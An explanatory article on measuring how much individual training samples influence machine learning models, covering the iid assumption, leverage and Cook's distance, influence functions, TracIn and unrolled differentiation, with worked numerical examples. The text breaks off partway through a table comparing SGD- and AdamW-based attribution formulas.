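# Sample influence in machine learning and the iid assumption

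## What the iid assumption says about training data

Sample influence is the effect that one training example has on a machine learning model: how far the model's predictions, or its errors, would move if somebody removed the example or gave it a different weight. Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples instead of hand-written instructions. To make a spam filter, a developer collects some thousands of emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam", and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly agree with the marks. The collection is the training set. Each email together with its mark, or label, is one sample. (In statistics "sample" usually means the whole collection; researchers who study influence use the word for a single example.)

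Most of the theory behind such algorithms assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that every sample comes from the same probability distribution and no draw affects another. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) give the example of a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from all eligible voters in the United States. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress that the distribution can be any at all, including one that occasionally produces wrong labels or very unusual inputs.

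### Training loss and loss on new data

A loss function puts a number on how bad a prediction is. For classification the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical predictions a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. What a developer cares about is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the distribution, which theorists call the risk. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. Anyone can compute the average loss over the n training samples, the empirical risk:

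empirical risk = (1/n) × (loss on sample 1 + loss on sample 2 + … + loss on sample n)

Under the iid assumption, the predictor with the lowest empirical risk should have a true risk close to the lowest available. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* sets out the principle of choosing that predictor. Fitting a line by least squares is an old example.

The iid assumption makes the average a sensible estimate of the risk. The samples are identically distributed, so each term in the sum has the risk as its expected value, and so does the average. The samples are also independent, so the errors of the separate terms tend to cancel. For a predictor chosen before looking at the data, with losses between 0 and 1 and 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the average overshooting the risk by more than 0.05 is at most about 0.7%, and the same bound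 holds for undershooting. If the training set were instead a single email copied 1,000 times, each entry would still have the right distribution and the average would still be correct in expectation, but it would be no more accurate than one observation.

A learning algorithm, however, picks its predictor because it does well on the training samples. A model that stored every training email with its label would have an empirical risk of zero but be useless on new mail. Theorists call the difference between risk and empirical risk the generalization gap, and say that a model generalizes when the gap is small. Vapnik addressed this problem by requiring empirical risk to be close to risk for every candidate predictor at once. A bound in Hardt and Recht implies that, with 10,000 iid samples and a million candidates, the gap stays below about 0.043 for all of them with 99% probability. The bound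 concerns an average over samples and does not measure how much any single sample contributed to the choice of predictor.

### The claim of equal influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Homology*, drew a further consequence from the assumption. Researchers commonly take samples to be iid, they wrote, and as such samples are "implicitly regarded as having equal influence" on a model's performance. Against this they cited work showing that certain training samples strongly affect a model's decisions on certain test samples, along with attacks that insert a few corrupted samples, methods that weight samples unequally, and methods that explain a prediction by pointing to representative examples. (Their own method scores each sample by its effect on the topological shape of the dataset.)

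This seems fair as a remark about habits, since a researcher who thinks of the data as 10,000 interchangeable draws has little reason to look at number 7,312. But it is mistaken about what the iid assumption implies, because it conflates four things that need not occur together.

The iid assumption describes how the training samples were drawn. Equal weight is a feature of the objective, empirical risk, which multiplies every loss by 1/n. A developer chooses this weighting and can use it on any data, whether iid draws or a hand-picked collection. Equal influence would be a fact about the result of training, which depends on factors outside the definition of iid. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that a sample's influence can depend on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the other samples in the training set and even the random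 seed.

The most direct way to measure a sample's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained without that sample. An average is about the smallest model that can illustrate this. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 is 6. Although each number has the same weight, 1/5, removing the 4 raises the mean to 6.5, while removing the 20 lowers it to 2.5.

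### Five points and a line

Fitting a line shows the same thing with more at stake. Take five samples whose inputs x are again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and fit a slope and an intercept by least squares, so that the line minimizes the average squared error. Statisticians have a measure, leverage, for the share of a point's fitted value that its own label sets. If someone raises the label by 1 and refits, the line at that point rises by the leverage. For a line with an intercept, Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, give a formula that comes to

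leverage = 1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx

where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of all inputs from their mean. Here the mean is 6 and Sxx is 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 196 = 250. The table adds labels to the example: 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first four points, which therefore lie exactly on the line y = x, and 10 for the last. The least-squares line through all five has a slope of 0.44.

| x | Label | Weight in the objective | Leverage | Label minus fitted value | Slope without this sample |
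|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.300 | −0.80 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/5 | 0.264 | −0.24 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/5 | 0.236 | 0.32 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.216 | 0.88 | 0.449 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/5 | 0.984 | −0.16 | 1.000 |

All five samples have the same weight, but the last one, at x = 20, determines 98.4% of its own fitted value. Removing it more than doubles the slope, while removing any other sample changes the slope by at most 0.023. The sample at x = 20 also has the smallest error of the five, because it pulls the line toward itself. Ranking the samples by error to find troublesome ones would therefore put x = 4 first and x = 20 last.

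Leverages add up to the number of fitted parameters (two here, a slope and an intercept), so the average over the five points is 0.4. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest examining any point with more than twice the average leverage. They write that when a point's leverage is exactly 1, the model in effect "dedicates a parameter" to that observation and fits it perfectly whatever its label.

A point with high leverage can have a large influence on the fit, but whether it does depends on its label. Had the label at x = 20 been 20, all five points would lie on y = x, and removing any one of them would leave the fitted line unchanged. Hoaglin and Welsch predicted the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 had the highest leverage, 0.604, just over their threshold of 0.6. Beam 1 had a leverage of only 0.418 but fitted the pattern much worse. Removing beam 1 shifted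 its own fitted value by 0.319; the same measure was 0.256 for beam 4. Removing either beam moved every coefficient by roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors. Removing beam 6, which also fitted rather badly but had low leverage, moved the coefficients about a quarter as much.

A point at 20 among points at 1 to 4 may come from a different distribution than the rest, but five numbers are too few to tell, and iid draws easily produce such datasets. If each input is independently 1, 2, 3, 4 or 20 with probability 1/5 each, exactly one of five draws is a 20 about 41% of the time, and in every one of those datasets the lone 20 has a leverage of at least 0.97. This unequal leverage comes from the shape of the distribution, which the iid assumption does not restrict, and from the way least squares responds to it.

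Equal leverage does occur, but it usually takes planning. Hoaglin and Welsch give the example of a two-way table, such as three fertilizers crossed with four soils, with one measurement in each cell. Under the usual model for such a table, every measurement has the same leverage, which is 0.5 for three rows and four columns. The leverages are equal because the experimenter balanced the inputs, and random draws from a population lack this balance.

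### What follows from exchangeability

The assumption does imply a weaker kind of equality, called exchangeability, which also holds for some data that are not iid. Random variables are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Informally, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) write in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Samples that are iid are exchangeable. Cards from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes how averaging several distributions can also produce dependence. For instance, if a coin toss selects one of two hospitals and every patient record is then drawn at random from that hospital, the records are exchangeable but not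 independent, because each record gives information about which hospital was chosen and therefore about the other records.

Suppose each sample's score depends only on the sample and the unordered collection it belongs to. If the samples are exchangeable, then their scores are too. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) go through the proof in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*. Reordering the samples doesn't change the collection, so it only reorders the scores in the same way. Since the reordered samples have the same joint distribution as the original samples, the reordered scores have the same joint distribution as the original scores.

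Barber and Tibshirani use this result for conformal prediction, a method of putting error margins around a model's predictions, but it also applies to leave-one-out influence, which compares the model trained on the whole collection with the model trained on the collection minus one sample. If the algorithm ignores the order of its data, neither model depends on that order. So before the draw, every sample's influence has the same distribution. Sample 1 and sample 5 have the same expected influence and, ties aside, the same chance of being the most influential. In the example of the line, each position has an expected leverage of exactly 0.4, provided the inputs are not all identical (identical inputs don't determine a unique line). After the draw, the leverages range from 0.216 to 0.984.

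The iid assumption guarantees that all samples have the same distribution of influence only if the training algorithm treats them symmetrically. Neural networks are usually trained on small batches of samples, one batch after another, and a sample's influence may depend on when its batch is processed. Shuffling the samples at random before training restores the symmetry, with the shuffle counted as part of the randomness. If the software instead goes through them once in a fixed order, the first and last positions can have different distributions of influence even though the samples are iid.

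### What limits the influence of one sample

Equal chances don't limit how large an influence can be. Some results in learning theory do limit it, and they also use the iid assumption.

Hardt and Recht define the average stability of an algorithm by replacing one training sample with a fresh draw, retraining, and measuring how much training on the fresh draw lowers the loss on it. They average this reduction over all positions in the training set and over the randomness of the data. They prove that for iid samples, this average equals the expected generalization gap. A model that generalizes well is therefore one in which samples have, on average, little influence on their own loss. The theorem doesn't determine how that influence is distributed across samples. An average of 0.01 over 10,000 samples could mean that every sample lowers its own loss by 0.01, or that 100 samples lower theirs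 by 1 and the other 9,900 have no effect.

Hardt and Recht instead need conditions on the loss to limit the influence of every sample. Suppose the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the parameters move, and its upward curvature is at least some constant μ. Then replacing any one of n samples changes the loss of the empirical risk minimizer, on any example, by at most 4L²/(μn). With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, that is 0.004. The bound keeps all influences small but doesn't make them equal. Its proof never uses the iid assumption, so it holds for any two datasets that differ in one sample, including datasets that an adversary put together.

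Ordinary least squares fails the condition because the squared error rises more steeply as the error grows. Raising the label at x = 20 by 1,000 raises the fitted line at that point by 984. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the potential influence of one outlier on a least-squares fit as unbounded, and iid sampling does not bound it.

### Where real data depart from the assumption

Actual training sets can violate the iid assumption. Samples that share an origin are not independent, such as copies of the same document, several photographs of one scene, or many records from one hospital. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention forecasting, where developers often cut training samples from overlapping stretches of one time series, so neighbouring samples share some of the same numbers. They also mention drug discovery. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose carefully which ones to test, and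 the labelled compounds are not independent draws from any population of compounds.

Dependence between samples changes their influence, though not always in the expected direction. If we add an exact copy of the fifth sample to the example, two samples have x = 20 and label 10, and the leverage of each is 0.496, down from 0.984 for the single sample. Removing one copy moves the line at x = 20 only from 10.08 to 10.16, but removing both moves it to 20. A developer who tested samples one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, because the remaining copy keeps the line almost in place.

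Identical distribution fails when the data a model meets in use come from a different distribution than its training data. This can happen because populations change over time, or because some of the voters on the pollster's list never answer the phone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Less Is Better*, say such a shift violates the basic assumption behind empirical risk minimization. They argue that when data are shifted or noisy, a model trained on a well-chosen subset can do better than one trained on all the samples. A training set with noisy labels can still be iid if every sample is equally likely to be mislabelled, because the errors are then part of the distribution. But if the labels that count in use are cleaner, the training distribution no longer matches the one in use.

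A shift also changes which influences matter. Removing the sample at x = 20 changes the prediction at x = 3 from 2.68 to 3, and the prediction at x = 20 from 10.16 to 20. Someone who will apply the line only to small inputs can nearly ignore that sample, but predictions for large inputs depend on it almost entirely.

Tampering violates the iid assumption more severely than copying or drift. An attacker who adds samples to a training set chooses them for their effect on the model, so these samples do not come from the same distribution as the rest. The symmetry argument then no longer applies, and even before training begins, the attacker's samples can have a larger expected influence than the others.

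## Estimating the effect of removing one sample

The slopes in the last column of the five-point table come from leave-one-out retraining, which took five extra fits, one per sample. Refitting a line is fast, but retraining a neural network once per sample is usually impractical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) counts one training run per sample plus one on the full dataset. A network that trains in a day on 50,000 images would need about 137 years of computing. Even that may not be enough, because two runs on identical data produce different networks if they start from different random parameters or process the data in a different order. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a sample's importance by its effect on the expected result over this randomness, and estimating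 an expectation takes several runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that for networks with several layers, finding one sample's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

### Shortcuts from statistics

Linear regression needs no retraining at all. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used an identity that gives the fit without a sample directly from the fit to all the data. One consequence is that if we delete a sample and refit, the error at that sample becomes

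error after deletion = error before deletion / (1 − leverage)

For the point at x = 20, this is −0.16 / 0.016 = −10. The line through the other four points predicts 20 there, and the label is 10, which gives the same difference of −10.

Cook combined error and leverage into a single measure of how far the coefficients move when a sample is deleted, now known as Cook's distance:

distance = (t² / p) × leverage / (1 − leverage)

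Here p is the number of fitted parameters and t is the sample's error divided by its standard error. A sample with leverage 0.9 and a t of 1 has the same distance as one with leverage 0.25 and a t of 5.2. Cook gave the distances a scale by comparing them with the confidence region around the coefficients, and suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis no deletion should move the estimate beyond the 10% region. In the five-point example, deleting x = 20, which has a distance of 92, moves the estimate to the edge of the 99.8% region. The next largest distance is 0.37, at x = 1.

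Cook also tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates US employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest t was 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most, to the edge of the 35% region. That year had neither the largest t nor the largest leverage. Cook noted that it was the first full year of the Korean War.

Other statisticians used calculus to measure how fast an estimate changes as a little weight shifts toward a given value, rather than deleting a sample. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described this rate as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" and used it to study how well estimators withstand bad data. For the mean, the rate at a value x is x minus the mean, so its size grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg,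 1982) is the standard reference for such methods in regression. Datasets of that period were small. In a 1980 paper, Cook and Weisberg worked with 24 samples and 10 parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this derivative to modern machine learning models. Let θ be the model's parameters and θ̂ the parameters that minimize the empirical risk R(θ). Koh and Liang assume that R is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point. They give one sample z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where L is the loss. Training is unchanged when ε is 0, and setting ε to −1/n removes z by cancelling the weight it already had.

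At the new minimum the gradient, which collects the slopes in all the parameters, must be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

where Δ is the distance the minimum has moved. If ε is small then so is Δ, and the gradient of R at the new minimum is roughly its value at the old minimum plus HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The old gradient is zero because θ̂ minimized R. In the second term, moving from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ makes a difference of order ε times Δ, which is small enough to drop. This leaves

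HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The parameters thus move at a rate of minus the inverse Hessian times the sample's gradient. By the chain rule, the loss on a test example changes by its own gradient times Δ. With ε = −1/n, the two minus signs cancel:

estimated change in test loss on removing z = (1/n) × ∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that the test loss would rise without the sample, so the sample was helping.

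The gradient of the training sample, on the right, measures how strongly that sample pulls on the parameters. In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, this pull is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives an email's label a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01. If the email had the opposite label and the model's prediction were the same, the factor would be 0.99. Samples with high loss therefore tend to have high influence.

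The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a movement by dividing it, in each direction, by the curvature. The curvature is small in directions where the samples vary little, because moving along them barely changes the average training loss. For example, if only one email in the training set contains a certain word, no other email's loss depends on the weight for that word, so this email's pull can move the weight a long way. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The gradient of the test example, on the left, then determines how much the movement affects the prediction. Even a large change to the weight for a rare word has no effect on a test email that doesn't contain the word.

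Koh and Liang checked that these factors were necessary by leaving them out, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for training loss, many images that should have had almost no influence received a high score. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, though many of the harmful images were 7s.

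### How far off the formula is

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 is 6, which is the value of θ that minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)² over these samples. At θ = 6, the gradient for the sample 20 is 6 − 20 = −14, and the Hessian is 1. The influence function therefore estimates that removing 20 changes the mean by −14/5 = −2.8. The true change is −3.5, from 6 to 2.5. For the sample 4, the gradient is 2, so the estimated change is 2/5 = +0.4, and the true change is +0.5.

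Both estimates are 4/5 of the true effect, and in general the factor for a mean is (n − 1)/n. They fall short because the derivation dropped a small term. Removing a sample also removes its share of the curvature, here one fifth, but the formula still uses the full curvature. Dividing −2.8 by the remaining curvature of 4/5 gives exactly −3.5. With 55,000 samples, the error for a mean would be about 0.002%.

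A large dataset doesn't always make the gap small, however. For least squares, comparing the formula with Cook's identity shows that the estimate equals the true change multiplied by (1 − leverage). The mean is the special case in which every sample has a leverage of 1/n. For the five-point line the results are much worse:

| x | Leverage | True change in slope on removal | Influence function's estimate |
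|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | −0.023 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 0.264 | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| 3 | 0.236 | +0.005 | +0.004 |
| 4 | 0.216 | +0.009 | +0.007 |
| 20 | 0.984 | +0.560 | +0.009 |

For the last sample, at x = 20, the estimate is too small by a factor of 62.5, and ranking the samples by it puts x = 1 first. The point at x = 20 supplies nearly all the curvature in its own direction, and the formula includes that curvature even though removing the point would remove it. Koh and Liang acknowledge that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much. Influence functions are least accurate for a sample that dominates the fit, which is often the one an analyst most wants to find.

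### Computing it for many parameters

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, so a million parameters would mean a trillion entries. Inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian. For each test example, they compute the vector s = H⁻¹ ∇L(test, θ̂) once, then take the dot product of s with the gradient of each training sample.

Finding s, which is H⁻¹ times the test gradient, requires only products of the Hessian H with vectors. Each product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector. An algorithm that Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product for one sample in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient. The method of conjugate gradients then uses these products to minimize a function whose minimum is at s. Each iteration passes through the whole training set. An exact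 answer can take p iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

For large datasets Koh and Liang preferred a stochastic method by Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan. It starts from the test gradient v and repeats the step

new estimate = v + old estimate − H × old estimate

With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is v divided by the curvature. To reduce computation, the method replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen sample, which equals H on average. This makes the estimates noisy, so Koh and Liang average several repetitions. The method also requires that the curvature not be too large, so they scale down the loss.

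### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The stochastic method was also accurate with ten repetitions of 5,000 steps, which is fewer steps in total than there were training images. A single repetition gave noisier results but still identified the most influential images.

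Logistic regression meets the assumptions of the derivation, but Koh and Liang also tried two models that don't. One was a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a corner where the derivative does not exist. The formula considerably overestimated the effects of removal until they replaced the corner with a smooth curve, after which the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95. The other was a convolutional network, a neural network for images, trained on a tenth of the data. It had not fully converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had directions of negative curvature, so they added a constant to the curvature in every direction. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation was 0.86.

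That is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test was mild. The network had only 2,616 parameters. After removing an image, Koh and Liang also continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones, which makes the new network more likely to stay close to the old one. For neural networks in general, Bae and colleagues call the connection between influence functions and actual removal "tenuous".

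### Four children and some mislabelled emails

Koh and Liang used the estimates to trace errors to their source. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using records of about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

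The influence estimates revealed the cause, but inspecting the model's coefficients did not, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified, each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children pushed the prediction toward the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

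Each of the four patients had the same weight in the objective as every other patient, about 1/20,000. The predictions were wrong because deleting the 20 children violated the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. But the four were so influential mainly because they were the only patients whose data carried any information about the coefficient for children. This could also happen with an iid sample from a population with very few children.

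The second case concerned wrong labels. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails, flipped the spam label on a random 10% of them, and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. They ordered the emails by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing a sample on the loss for that same sample. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking emails at random or in order of training loss. The comparison with training loss is more informative, because an influential sample can have a small error, like x = 20 on the five-point line. That point ranks first in self-influence when measured by retraining but third when estimated, because its high leverage again makes the estimate inaccurate.

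Because the flips were random, they violated the iid assumption only by creating a mismatch with the clean labels in the test set.

### Following the training run

Influence functions are computed only at the end of training and assume that it reached a minimum of the loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that follows the model through training instead. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on some training samples. If each step uses one sample, we can measure how much the loss on a test example falls at that step and credit the fall to that sample. The credits of all samples add up to exactly the total fall in the test example's loss over the run.

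In practice each step uses a batch of samples, and nobody knows in advance which test examples will be of interest. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate the credit for a step by

learning rate × (gradient of training sample · gradient of test example)

divided by the batch size. The learning rate sets the length of the step. The product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. They evaluate it only at checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The method needs no Hessian, although, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

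Garima and colleagues repeated the label test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. TracIn's self-influence ranking placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in its top 20%, while influence functions placed less than half there. Both methods used only the last layer because the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. Success at this task is also weak evidence that a method predicts the effect of removing a sample. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that finding wrong labels does not require precise influence estimates, and that a method using random projections of the gradients, without curvature information, did slightly better than one that used the Hessian.

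TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If a training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing, as with the duplicated point on the line. TracIn still assigns influence to both copies, because both changed the model's parameters during training. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is useful for tracing where a prediction came from, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to delete a single image.

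Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect of removing a sample by following the training run. It treats the run as one long calculation and computes the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the sample's weight. A sample shifts the parameters at the step that uses it, and each later step changes that shift. Suppose we estimate a mean by moving the current guess a tenth of the way toward one sample at each step. Every step shrinks earlier shifts by a tenth, so after 20 more steps only 12% of a shift is left. TracIn would instead count the effect the sample had at the step that used it.

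Unrolling does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for the order of the data. Bae and colleagues also point out that influence functions give large influence along directions of low curvature because they assume that training goes all the way to the new minimum. A run that stops early moves little in those directions, so unrolling gives them less influence.

The straightforward calculation is limited by memory because it has to store the parameters at every training step. As of 2024, the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a handful of checkpoints, and they applied it to a language model with 120 million parameters. With a single segment, SOURCE approximately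 reduces to the influence function.

Exact calculation has since come to require less computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes an algorithm called REPLAY that differentiates through large training runs using an amount of computation comparable to training. Ilyas and Engstrom built on it in *MAGIC* (2025), which predicts the effects of removing training data almost exactly. Each derivative covers every training sample, but only for a single test example or other chosen output. The calculation also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that its validity depends on the training recipe and that the numbers can overflow over a full run. MAGIC holds the random starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so it calculates a sample's influence in one particular run, whereas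 Bae and colleagues aim to estimate the average over many runs.

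## How reliable influence estimates are for neural networks

The influence function relies on four assumptions, all of which neural networks usually violate: the training loss has a single minimum, training reaches it, the Hessian there is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction), and training twice on the same data gives the same model.

A neural network's loss has many minima. The formula describes how the minimum nearest the trained parameters shifts when a sample is removed from the training data. If retraining ends at a different minimum, the predictions may change in ways the formula doesn't account for.

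Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches any minimum, so the gradient of the empirical risk, g, is not zero. Keeping g in the derivation gives

Δ = −H⁻¹g − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The first term is the remaining distance to the minimum, which the parameters would travel with or without the sample. The influence function contains only the second term, so it compares two models that have both been trained to a minimum, neither of which is the developer's model.

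The Hessian of a network usually has directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward. In a flat direction, the curvature is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. In a downward direction, the formula divides by a negative number, which reverses the sign, so a helpful sample can look harmful. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature, as Koh and Liang did for their convolutional network. If two directions have curvatures of 0.001 and 1, the undamped formula multiplies the gradients there by 1,000 and 1. With a damping constant of 0.1, the multipliers become 9.9 and 0.91. Damping keeps the estimate from becoming very large, but it also changes what the estimate measures.

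The formula is supposed to predict how a model changes when it is retrained without a sample. Because training is random, that change combines the sample's effect with the ordinary difference between runs.

### Early tests

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. The accuracy also varied with the test example and with whether training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. A year later, in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard reported that influence functions, TracIn and three other methods were all extremely sensitive to the random starting parameters, the order of the data and the batch size. They concluded that leave-one-out retraining was a poor standard for judging such methods,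 since a sample's influence depends on the state of the model and on the other samples.

In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues proposed that the formula estimates the result of a different kind of retraining. This retraining starts from the current parameters, stays close to them, keeps the network's outputs on the training data roughly the same, and raises the loss on the one sample. Influence functions predicted its result well, even for networks where they predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly. The formula thus describes how an existing network would adjust to unlearn a sample, which can be quite different from a network trained without the sample.

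In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa and colleagues found that influence estimates also lose their predictive power as training continues, in both language and image models. Two runs that differ only in the weight of one sample start out close together, but their parameters drift apart, and a linear estimate predicts the difference only for a while.

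### A dataset determines a distribution of models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes the randomness of training in the definition of influence. It treats a dataset as determining a probability distribution over models, from which each training run draws one. A sample's influence on a measurement, such as the loss on a test example, is the difference between the measurement's distributions with and without that sample in the training data.

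Most earlier work in effect compared two distributions by the change in the mean. Other options include the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice of measure can change which sample ranks as most influential. In a synthetic regression problem with one input variable, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that sample x30 had the largest effect on the average prediction at a test input, but x31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance. Removing x31 moved the average only modestly but made the predictions of different training runs spread much further apart, so someone who compared only averages could easily overlook it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would change the variance of a measurement but hardly its mean, and retraining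 confirmed these predictions.

They defend influence functions against the early tests on similar grounds. Removing one sample from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so a comparison of a few runs mostly measures noise. For instance, if the removal shifts the mean loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, the shift is twice its standard error only after about 800 runs on each dataset. A low correlation with a handful of retrained models is therefore weak evidence either for or against an estimator.

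Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence function without assuming a single minimum. They apply unrolled differentiation as training continues with suitably shrinking steps. If the parameters settle at a local minimum, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function at that minimum, plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. If they settle at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, the estimate diverges. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled and influence function estimates rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. The derivation still requires long training and fast convergence near the minimum, so it replaces the first of the four assumptions but keeps a version of the second.

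If influence is defined as a change in the distribution of results across training runs, there may be no single ranking of samples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one sample always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The two removals have the same mean effect. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first sample, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

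Panda and colleagues define a sample's influence by how easily someone could tell, from the measurement, whether the sample was in the training set. In general, describing this takes a whole curve of error rates, and the curves of two samples can cross. But they show that when training consists of many similar steps, the curve approaches one that depends on a single number, μ. Detecting the sample is then as easy as telling which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. If the sample is equally likely to have been included or removed, the best guess from one measurement is right 52% of the time for μ = 0.1 and 93% for μ = 3.

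To show the effect of data order, Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the first two images of one class. The same image received a much higher influence score when it came early than when it came later. The images had not changed, so the difference came from the training procedure, not from how the data were sampled. Influence functions, TracIn and a third gradient-based method, TRAK, all gave inconsistent results across data orders. Panda and colleagues' own estimator, f-INE, which compares gradients from batches with and without the sample over the steps of a single run, was much more consistent. Consistent scores can still be wrong, though, and a single run has only one set of starting parameters.

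### Predicting one particular run

Another way to deal with randomness is to hold it fixed, as MAGIC does when it differentiates through a single training run. Its predictions are almost exact, which suggests that the complexity of neural networks alone does not make linear estimates fail. But MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each test output, so it is impractical for thousands of outputs.

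Methods that follow the training run need less computation but are much less accurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested them on a narrow task. They removed a sample from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged and recorded the loss on a validation example. Existing formulas are based on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step simply follows the gradient of a batch. Most developers of modern networks use AdamW, an optimizer that sets each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Removing a sample from one batch changes those averages and hence the later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

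| Network and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
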